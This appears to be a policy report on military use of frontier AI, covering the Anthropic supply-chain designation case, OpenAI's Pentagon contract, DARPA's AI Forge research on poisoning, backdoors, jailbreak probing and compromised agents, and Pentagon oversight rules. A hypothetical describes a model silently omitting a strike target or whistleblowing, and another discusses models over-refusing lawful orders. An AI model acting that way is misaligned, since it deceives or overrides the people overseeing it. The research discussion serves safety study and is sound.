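The D.C. Circuit majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). That view could affect every supplier, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some things. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't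 send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a risk too.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December. Until it rules, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation and the other stays in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

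### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI seemed to have won the limits that the Department had refused Anthropic.

The contract language that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. American policy does not require a person to approve every shot, so the clause may not cover some autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even where law and policy allowed the use.

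OpenAI pointed to other protections. It said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Department can't loosen the limits by changing its policy. OpenAI would also provide its models only through the cloud, which makes it hard to put one inside a drone, and would keep its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Department's business to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

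On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national security work that list the same three bans in their broad form, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The principles also say that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. But if the principles are broader than the contract, only the contract binds the Department.

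### What can a contract enforce on a classified network?

Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company can't see the Department's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. If an analyst used Claude to profile thousands of Americans, the company would probably learn about it only from a leak.

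OpenAI could enforce more if its software can block requests and its staff can see how the Department uses the models, but how much they see is not public. A forbidden project can also look harmless when it is split into separate prompts. For a surveillance programme, a user might ask a model to match phone numbers with addresses in one prompt, sort the addresses by city in another, and summarise what the residents have posted online in a third.

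A supplier that discovered a breach could complain, sue or refuse to provide its next model. Since the September ruling, a supplier that refuses may face a designation of its own. The contract terms still have some value, because government lawyers take them seriously and an official who objects to a project can point to the clause that forbids it.

The effects of training remain in a model after the developer has lost all access to it. A model trained to refuse to help with mass surveillance will tend to refuse on a classified network too, regardless of what the contract allows.

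### Should a model ever refuse an order?

A model's own values might lead it to disobey a lawful order. Suppose a model helping to plan a strike has data showing that the target is a mosque, but lacks access to a more highly classified report that fighters have turned the building into an arsenal. If the model openly refuses, the planners lose some time and a person takes over, but if it silently leaves the target off the list, nobody knows that anything is missing. It might also report the planners to someone outside, and CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as a possible form of misalignment. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction for its general-access models. Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but may not deceive or sabotage the people it works for.

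The opposite worry is that a fully obedient model would carry out an unlawful order. American soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. In 1968, while American troops were killing hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians and got the civilians out. A ruler who wants an army to fire on protesters needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. If obedient models do the surveillance, planning and logistics, far fewer people have the chance to refuse.

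A model that refuses unlawful orders will also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose 10 of 100,000 orders are unlawful, and the model refuses 9 of them but also 1% of the lawful ones. It refuses about 1,009 orders, of which about 1,000 are lawful, and commanders will soon want the refusals removed. It would work better if the model paused and sent each doubtful order to a military lawyer. At 10 minutes each, the 1,009 reviews take about 168 hours, which is manageable for a large headquarters. A missile-defence crew has no time for this, so its lawyers would have to settle the rules in advance. Legal review also fails if the lawyer answers to the person who gave the unlawful order.

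### Developer, armed forces or legislature?

Developers know the most about how their models fail, and the way they train them already determines much of what the models will do. The strongest objection to letting developers decide is that nobody elected them. A chief executive could change a limit on the use of force after poor quarterly earnings, and voters would have no say. Anthropic can answer that it was only choosing what to sell, and that the Department could buy elsewhere. That answer is weaker if only a few companies can build the best models, or if they all adopt the same limits.

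"Any lawful use" leaves the decision to the armed forces, which know the operation, bear legal responsibility for it and answer to an elected government. But the Department's own lawyers interpret the law, often in secret, and where the law is old or doesn't address a use, requiring lawfulness rules out very little. Amodei made this point about surveillance. A use can also be lawful even if the model isn't good enough for it.

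A legislature could set the same limits for every supplier and every future government, after a public debate. But Congress is slow and sees little of what happens on classified networks, while the Department wants new models within 30 days of their release. Rules about reliability may therefore be out of date before they pass. Delay is less of a problem for a ban on a use, such as mass surveillance of Americans, because the ban need not mention any particular model. The bill from Banks and Gillibrand concentrates on what suppliers must report.

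Parts of all three answers could be combined. Congress could forbid certain uses, developers could disclose what they have trained their models to refuse and where the models fail, and commanders could decide the rest. An independent reviewer would still have to check the developers' claims about reliability. Lin and the appeals judges ruled on speech, procedure and procurement law, and neither court had to decide whether Claude can safely control a weapon.

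## What alignment research do defence organisations pay for, and should it be done there?

Researchers might be able to determine whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon, which courts can't do. American defence agencies now fund some of this work, though they rarely call it alignment research. They mostly fund interpretability, control and protection against attack, and the amounts are small compared with what they spend on using AI.

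### How AI Forge works

AI Forge is the defence programme most directly concerned with frontier models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for the programme and told DARPA to lead research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with NSF and CAISI. In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each area. DARPA published these on 1 June and asked universities to describe what they could contribute.

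DARPA takes the nearly 130 responses as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. But answering such a request doesn't commit a university to anything, so the responses are mainly evidence that universities would like the funding.

AI Forge's manager, Marge (2026), argues in *Frontier AI for National Security* that "the market will not solve this organically". Companies have the best models and the computing power to study them, but concentrate on products. Universities have researchers who can work on problems that won't lead to a product, but few can afford experiments on frontier models. AI Forge is meant to give university teams access to the models and computing power. In return, companies get early access to the software and a chance to recruit the researchers.

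The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition. GovSignals, the contractor that operates the programme's website, lists the rules on its page *About AI Forge*. In each cycle a university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council invites some teams to a Pitch Day, chooses the winners, and gives them 12 months to produce results. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source licence.

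DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped funding at $1.5 million per project, excluding cloud computing costs. A Department press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, puts funding for AI Forge at $40 million but does not state the period covered or how much comes from each agency. If all of the money went to projects at the first-cycle cap, it would fund 26 of them.

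The first cycle had closed to applicants by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The programme then had 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and no award or Pitch Day result seems to have become public by early December. The organisers have already replaced the challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, in four areas instead of three. The new area, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Another new challenge is how to control AI that runs research and experiments by itself. In late November, the page still listed the schedule as due on 23 October.

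DARPA plans to revise its list of challenges every six months because the field moves quickly. But a team that wins a one-year award will finish its project after the list has changed twice, and may then find that nobody is funding the next step.

CAISI, one of the three partners, has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.

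### Research on deliberate attacks

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. Most of the problems in this part of AI Forge get worse when the attacker also uses AI.

Developers who can't find every poisoned file in their training data could try to limit the damage a few of them can do. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published one method for this in 2020. Suppose an army wants a model that recognises radars in photographs. It divides the training photographs into 100 groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. A poisoned photograph can affect only the model that trained on it. If 60 models vote "radar" and 40 vote "lorry", an enemy who planted nine photographs can change at most nine votes, so "radar" still wins by at least 51 to 49.

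This guarantee holds even if nobody finds the poisoned photographs. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, which would make it far weaker than a frontier model, and the army has to run all 100 to get one answer. DARPA wants methods that similarly limit the influence of suspect data on very large models, and tests that detect a backdoor's effects when the data behind it can't be found.

An attacker can also look for weaknesses by trying one prompt after another. Suppose a filter stops all but one in 10,000 malicious prompts. A person entering one prompt a minute would need about a week of nonstop typing to get one through, while software sending 1,000 a second would need about 10 seconds. DARPA therefore wants defences that recognise this probing and respond, for example by slowing down a suspicious account. The aim is to make attacks take more time and effort, since no filter will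 stop all of them.

Groups of agents create a different problem, because an enemy who takes over one agent can use it to mislead the others. Suppose five drones estimate the distance to a convoy. Four report 10 kilometres, and the fifth, which the enemy controls, reports 60. The average is 20 kilometres, but the median is still 10. A group of five that uses the median can tolerate two false reports of any size, but not three. If all five drones run the same model, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. DARPA wants agents that can cooperate safely when some of them are untrustworthy, and that can identify and isolate the untrustworthy ones during a mission.

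Another challenge concerns models that keep learning after deployment. A model that monitors a port might raise an alarm whenever the number of lorries at night is 20% above the average for the past week. If an enemy adds 1% more lorries each night, the average rises too, and after 70 nights the traffic has doubled without triggering an alarm. DARPA wants ways to tell such manipulation from innocent change, and to remove what a model has learned from bad data without retraining it from scratch.

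DARPA argues that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. It says periodic retraining is often too slow for a changing battlefield, which may be true of electronic warfare, where an enemy can switch frequencies within minutes. But if a model changes every day, its test results are out of date within a day. For the port, a force could retrain the model once a month and test each version before using it. Whether continual learning is worth the risk seems to depend heavily on the task.

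DARPA wants common measures of robustness that certifying officials can use to compare systems. A claim that a model resisted 99% of attacks means little if the testers used only attacks the developer already knew about. A useful benchmark would need attackers who change their methods after seeing the defence, but would still have to give similar results when a second team repeated it.

### Other American programmes

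Defence agencies were paying for research on AI reliability long before ChatGPT. Examples include the Explainable AI programme, which ended in 2021, and GARD, a programme on deceiving image classifiers. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI from 2018 through a campaign called AI Next. That sum covered AI of every kind, much of it unrelated to safety. A later initiative, AI Forward, focused on making AI trustworthy.

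IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019. Of the older programmes, it is the closest to today's worries about compromised models. Research teams received collections of models and had to identify the ones with hidden triggers. Testers could score the answers exactly because they knew which models contained triggers, but a buyer of a commercial frontier model doesn't have that information.

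Several DARPA programmes work on narrower parts of the problem. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do. These would be more useful than test results because they could cover cases nobody had tested. SABER is building a red team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules that a person can check.

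The Department also pays for similar work through its ordinary university grants. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project called SOLIR that aims to combine learning from data with rule-based reasoning. Soheil Feizi, who worked on the voting method for poisoned data, leads Maryland's share of it. A radar model built this way might learn from photographs what radars look like and also follow a written rule that air-defence radars need a power supply. The rule would be easy to inspect, but someone would have to write rules for everything the system has to handle, and rule-based AI has failed at open-ended work in the past for this reason.

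AICRAFT was a much smaller experiment, funded by DARPA. The company AE Studio offered to lend its engineers to six alignment researchers for two weeks each, because many researchers have more ideas than time to test them. Each researcher would spend about four hours in total and receive $1,000, while the engineers built and ran the experiments. DARPA might then extend the most promising project by three months. Two weeks may be enough to show that an idea fails an easy test, but it is rarely enough to show that the idea would work on a frontier model.

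ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a group in a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, will also work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on flawed reasoning, leaks of sensitive information and other weaknesses of language models. NIST says the work should support the use of these models in intelligence analysis.

### British research

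Britain has placed its main alignment funding outside defence. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, which is part of the civilian science ministry, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for researchers in Britain and abroad. AI companies have since added money to the fund. The grants cover alignment and control in general, and researchers don't have to solve a military problem.

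The Ministry of Defence's laboratory, Dstl, contributes more to security research. It is a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, along with the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and several universities. The government announced the laboratory in November 2024 with about £8 million in funding. Civilian bodies therefore fund most of the work on misalignment, while the security services mainly help protect models from compromise.

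### How much money is this?

The $40 million for AI Forge is about 0.3% of the $13.4 billion the Department requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. It is 5% of the $800 million maximum value of the four contracts the Department gave to frontier laboratories in July 2025. The press release that mentions AI Forge also announces $200 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories.

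These comparisons are rough. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, many of which contain no frontier model, and a budget request can differ from actual spending. The contract figures are ceilings. The $40 million excludes DARPA's other programmes, classified research, and the testing that each weapons project pays for from its own budget. It may also exclude the computing power that companies provide. Developers also do a great deal of safety research on their own models, which benefits the Pentagon but doesn't appear in its accounts.

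It is fairer to compare AI Forge with basic science programmes. The grant scheme that funds SOLIR gave $150 million to 20 university teams this year, chosen from 451 initial applications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. Those teams study subjects ranging from quantum optics to materials for hypersonic flight. AI Forge is a respectable research programme by that standard, but it still looks small relative to the problem, because the Department already gives millions of people access to models that nobody can explain.

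### Would companies do this research anyway?

DARPA's main argument for AI Forge is that companies neglect its challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Companies have a reason to underinvest even in research that would help all of them. Suppose a test for backdoors costs $10 million to develop and would save each of eight laboratories $3 million. Together they would save $24 million, but no laboratory will pay $10 million to save $3 million, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to develop the test. A government can pay once and let everyone use the result. AI Forge's open-source rule fits this reasoning well.

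But the argument does not apply equally to all the challenges. A bank also wants agents that don't leak its customers' data, and any company whose model reads email has to worry about hidden instructions. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens and studied evaluation awareness in its own models. Few civilian customers need an agent that can move between Secret and Top Secret files, or a group of drones that keeps working after the enemy has captured two of them. Defence money is likely to make more difference on problems like these than on problems that laboratories already need to solve for their other customers.

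The companies may also expect other benefits, since DARPA tells them that taking part will help them "expand national security credibility" and shape how the next generation of AI is verified. A supplier that helps design the tests knows how its models fail, so it can make the tests more realistic, but it can also steer them away from its own weak points. Eight companies helped choose the original 15 challenges, so somebody without a model to sell should help decide which tests the Pentagon adopts.

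### What could the military add?

Armed forces have data and settings that no university can reproduce, such as real intelligence reports and exercises that show how tired officers use a model. Researchers would need these data and settings to build the realistic tests that CNAS recommends.

AI Forge, as designed, makes little use of this advantage. Its projects must be fundamental research, which normally means unclassified work that researchers are free to publish. The programme promises data relevant to real operations, but under those rules it can't give university teams classified reports. It also excludes national laboratories and federally funded research centres, where many staff already have clearances.

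A programme could instead divide the work. A university team could build a detector for false reports using invented examples, and publish the code. Cleared testers could then run it on real classified reports and publish only the score. If the detector caught 90% of the invented false reports but only 55% of the real ones, the researchers would learn that their examples were too easy, without seeing any classified material. They would not learn why the real ones were harder to catch, which would make the next version harder to design.

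The Department could also use its buying power, but its requirements would produce better alignment only if officials refused to buy models that failed to meet them. It has already deployed frontier models that could both hide their objectives and behave unpredictably in a new situation. Some supporters of defence funding argue that armed forces can't use models with either fault and so have to pay for alignment, but the evidence for this is weak.

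### Secrecy

Scientists need to be able to repeat each other's experiments, and classification usually prevents this. If a military laboratory claims that its monitor catches 99% of sabotage attempts, outsiders can't check whether the attempts were hard to detect or whether the monitor works on other models.

The history of encryption shows how secret research can both help and harm security. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) helped IBM design the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and government offices. Some of its design choices were secret, and academics suspected that the agency had built in a weakness. Around 1990, two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful method of attacking ciphers and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had already known of the method and had kept quiet about it at the NSA's request.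 Their secret research had strengthened the standard against the attack, but other ciphers remained exposed for more than 15 years because their designers didn't know the attack existed. The NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which eventually made the standard too weak.

The same conflict could arise with AI. An agency might discover a phrase that makes most language models ignore their instructions. It could warn the developers, who would fix their models, or save the phrase for use against Chinese systems. If it keeps the phrase secret, American models stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

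AI Forge avoids much of this problem by expecting open-source results. It restricts who can take part more than what they can publish. Foreign researchers need government approval to take part and can't lead a project unless they are permanent residents. These rules protect the work from spies, but they also exclude some of the people best able to do it, since many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad.

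### Judging your own systems

An organisation that has promised its commanders a system may not want to hear that the system fails. In the Second World War, American submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran about 10 feet too deep and often passed beneath its target. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo and hardly tested it with live warheads, blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net to measure how deep they ran. The Bureau accepted the result that August, but the torpedo's detonators also had faults, and the Navy did not fix all of them until late 1943.

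Military researchers can be candid if their careers don't depend on the programme they examine. Lockwood and the Bureau were both part of the Navy, but Lockwood commanded the submarines and had good reason to want torpedoes that exploded, whereas the Bureau had a design to defend. The problem was therefore not simply that the armed forces were testing their own weapon. John Hawley also criticised the Army's Patriot training from inside an Army laboratory.

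That condition may be harder to meet for AI, because senior officials are pressing for its adoption. Emil Michael, who is responsible for the Department's research, also led its move to new commercial models and speaks publicly about how well they work. A DARPA project that found those models unfit for targeting would be bad news for Michael, who oversees the agency.

### Does better control lead to riskier uses?

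Safer technology can lead people to take bigger risks. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in every 1,000 tasks, and a headquarters gives it 10,000 tasks a year, so it makes about 10 serious errors a year. Researchers then reduce the rate to one in 5,000, and in response the headquarters gives the model 100,000 tasks a year. The model now makes about 20 serious errors a year, and if the new tasks include choosing targets, each error may do more harm.

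DARPA and NSF want AI Forge to make models more reliable and increase their use. Their stated central hypothesis is that the programme's research can accelerate adoption by industry and federal agencies.

The objection is weak for ordinary office work. GenAI.mil reached 2 million weekly users before AI Forge had announced any projects, so better research would probably make existing use safer without expanding it much. The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons. If AI Forge made models reliable enough, Dario Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of them would no longer apply, and forces could use AI to kill people in situations where a person currently has to decide. Some people would welcome that because the weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, while others would consider it the worst possible result of a safety programme.

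The headquarters in the example could avoid the extra errors by limiting the total number of serious errors. If it accepts 10 a year, a model that makes one in every 5,000 tasks may do 50,000 tasks a year, not 100,000. Few organisations set such limits, and the headquarters would also need a lower limit for more dangerous work.

### Researchers who refuse

Some researchers won't work for the military. When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT to alignment researchers, an opponent of war compared this to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. On this view, a military is one of the most dangerous possible users of AI. A model aligned with a military does what that military wants, which doesn't protect the people the military attacks. The critic wanted models to have firm moral principles of their own, including respect for the law.

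Supporters of the project replied that refusing would not stop the Department from building AI systems, and would only leave fewer people who understand alignment working on them. They also said that AICRAFT was basic research, like the work NSF funds, and that demanding peaceful values is not a technical method for producing them.

There is some historical support for the case for doing this research in defence organisations. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Maven continued without Google, which now supplies models to the Department. The protest led Google to promise publicly not to build AI for weapons, a promise it maintained until 2025, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology.

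A weakness of the supporters' argument is that it could justify helping with almost anything that someone else would otherwise do. The researchers' skills can also be used for purposes they dislike. For example, a better method of steering models could suppress refusals with less damage to accuracy than FitzGerald and colleagues caused. A researcher can judge a single project more easily than "military alignment" as a whole. Someone who would never help to remove a model's refusal to attack civilians might reasonably work on detecting poisoned data, which protects hospitals as well as armies.

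### Where should the research take place?

An in-house laboratory can use classified data, send staff to watch exercises, and work on one problem for decades. But government salaries are far below those at frontier laboratories, and an in-house team may lack access to the newest models' parameters. An in-house laboratory suits work that depends on military details, such as how a Patriot crew responds to an alarm.

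University grants bring in researchers who have no stake in a weapons programme and who publish what they find. The grants also help train students, but the work is usually slow. A doctoral student may need five years, during which developers will replace their models many times. In a proposal on the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page, policy researchers warn that traditional bureaucracy could leave federal research permanently behind. AI Forge's one-year projects address this, but they favour work that can show a result quickly. A general theory of why models learn wrong objectives would probably take longer, so five-year grants are still worth having.

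An independent institute can test many developers' models with the same methods, and it has no battlefield deadlines. Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest existing example, and its work on GPT-6 Astra shows that a civilian body can get access to a leading model. Such an institute still depends on the government for its budget and on developers for access. If CAISSI's senior officials do move to the White House, they will be closer to the people who make AI policy, which may give their findings more influence. The move may also make it harder to publish findings that embarrass those people.

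The Department could instead make safety research a condition of its contracts. Developers know their models best and can examine every parameter. If the four laboratories spent 1% of their contracts' maximum value on research for the Department, they would spend $8 million, a fifth of AI Forge's reported budget. But each developer would be judging its own product and might treat the results as trade secrets. A better condition would require the developer to let cleared outside researchers record a model's activations and publish their methods. Without that access, a university team can study open models and hope that the results carry over, but it can't examine the inside of the model that a targeting officer is using.

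## Which rules and offices oversee these models?

Pentagon policies and acts of Congress apply more widely than contracts, which each bind only one supplier, but few of these policies and acts yet control how staff use chatbots. The Pentagon's AI principles are mostly advisory, its strictest AI policy covers only weapons, and Congress has given it until 2028 to assess the main AI systems it uses.

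### Ethical principles and responsible-AI tenets

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Department tests it within those uses throughout its life. A governable system lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch it off.

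The principles cover chatbots as well as weapons, but they suit a tool with a single defined use, such as turning a travel request into a form, much better than a general-purpose chatbot like those on GenAI.mil.

In a May 2021 memo, the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six "tenets" of responsible AI, covering areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A plan published in 2022 divided this work into 64 tasks. Alissa Czyz, who directed a recent GAO review, described the tenets as something the Department "has signaled that should be implemented", but not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

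Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 redefined "responsible AI" to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military work, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. Under this definition, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance counts against Claude, however accurate the model is. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

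### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is binding and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. For example, a commander could send a drone against the air-defence radars in a certain valley and let it choose which radar to hit.

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops use the weapon, the same officials have to approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the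 annual defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

The directive covers weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that only gives advice. It also excludes cyber tools. If Maven ranked 40 possible targets and an officer approved each one in ten seconds, the directive would count the officer as the person who selected them, and no under secretary would have to review the model that ranked them. If the same model ran on a drone and selected the targets itself, it would need both approvals.

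*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. No revised version seems to have become public.

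### Which binding rules reach a chatbot?

An official must approve a chatbot's security before staff can use it on a Pentagon network. This requirement slowed the move onto classified networks. But the approval mainly concerns whether the system protects its data, so a chatbot could pass and still invent the contents of a ship's manifest.

A newer rule covers AI that writes software. The Department's chief information officer approved it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI produces and must treat that code as unverified. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

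When an Army programmer uses a chatbot to rewrite part of a radar's safety software, another person must check the change. If the radar later fails, investigators can look up which model produced the code. The rule that requires this doesn't cover an analyst who asks the same chatbot what a Chinese ship is carrying. An equivalent rule for intelligence would treat every AI-generated finding as unverified and require a record of the model and sources used. Officials preparing to board the ship would then know from the start that AI had helped write the report.

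Other binding rules apply whatever tool a soldier uses. A commander who orders an attack must still obey the law of war, but that law governs the attack and sets no maximum error rate for the model.

### The defence act for 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, and most of its successful AI legislation has been part of these acts (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It binds the Department, but its AI provisions mostly order officials to write standards and let them decide the content.

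Section 1533 matters most for frontier models. It gave the Department until 1 June 2026 to set up a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to develop a standard way of assessing models. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish its framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The Department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

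U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) defines a system as major if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, it is connected to an important information system (such as one whose compromise would cause serious harm), and it supports military operations or the Department's other work. The last condition excludes systems still in research or testing. GenAI.mil and Maven would almost certainly qualify, but a model that helps 40 officers plan nuclear strikes would not, because too few people use it.

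The user threshold is easy to administer but measures danger poorly. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users and be especially hard to monitor. Small systems may still get some scrutiny because the team must also write guidelines for models the Department is considering, but only major systems have a deadline for assessment.

The deadlines are also long compared with the Department's 30-day target for adopting new models. The last date for assessing major systems is about 24 months after the act. If the Department replaced its main model every three months, it would have used about eight models by then, and an assessment of the eighth would provide little information about the first seven.

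Section 1533 doesn't set a passing score or require the Department to stop using a system that performs badly. Leaving test scores out of a statute is reasonable, since a score that is hard to reach in 2025 may be easy in 2027. But Congress could have required officials to explain in writing why they were keeping a system that had failed the Department's own assessment.

Kraus suspects the framework will emphasize safety less than the text of the act implies, because Hegseth's strategy allows more risk. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down. The board could press for a lenient interpretation of an act of Congress, though it can't repeal one.

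Section 1534 of the act required the Department to set up a task force by 1 April 2026 and to brief Congress by 1 August. The task force promotes sandboxes where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. These are for training people as much as for testing models. For example, a supply officer could ask a model to plan a month of fuel deliveries, see where the plan fails, and learn what to check before anyone relies on such a plan. The section does not specify what results a tool needs before it leaves the sandbox, and Basumallik and colleagues recommend that the task force define them.

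U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) creates a committee to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services are members. The committee must propose ethical, policy and technical limits on advanced AI and assess whether commanders could still override it.

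The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, and its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The Department has to publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it could meet as few as three times before the report is due. It has no dedicated staff or budget.

By 30 June 2026, nothing public showed whether the committee existed, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Department may still have met the deadline, because the act doesn't require an announcement. Senator Banks had asked for a briefing in March. Basumallik and colleagues think even one or two persistent members of Congress could stop the committee from becoming a formality.

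Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, based on how risky each use is. A tool that translates newspapers might need a short test, while one that identifies weapons in satellite images would need a much longer one. Section 6602 requires each agency to track how well its AI systems work and how safe, lawful and trustworthy they are. Such standards might prevent another mistake like the one about the Chinese ship, but section 6603 may not have covered that case because the analyst worked for a military command.

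The act will also bind companies through Section 1513, which requires the Department to develop security standards against threats such as poisoned data, tampering and disloyal employees, and then add them to its procurement rules. The standards mainly guard against compromise rather than misalignment. The Department must also weigh their security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will give the risks enough weight.

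Section 1061 deals with autonomous weapons. When the Department waives Directive 3000.09, it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days and give the reason for the waiver and its length. The section doesn't clearly require a second notice if the Department later extends the waiver, for example from six months to three years. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to add that requirement.

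### What could the next act add?

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons to include a way to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. If an autonomous drone hit an ambulance, investigators would know whose decision to examine.

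The Senate committee's version sets much more detailed rules for these weapons. It keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review. The two versions also include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Department, and on using AI agents at scale. Incident reporting would improve oversight of chatbots more than new weapons rules would, because the public record of chatbot failures now consists mostly of leaks.

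None of this was law by mid-November. Congress still had to agree on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. The two parties disagreed about the size of the defence budget and possible new military action against Iran. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon. If the current Congress doesn't finish the act before the new one meets in January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again. The 2026 act stays in force either way.

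### The audit of October 2026

GAO published its review of the Department's responsible-AI work on 14 October. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department about one AI project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, most of the ten had taken at least first steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets.

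Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations. A careful team should find risks, so it may be more worrying that the other four reported none. The survey doesn't show whether a project with no reported risks was safe or whether nobody had examined it closely.

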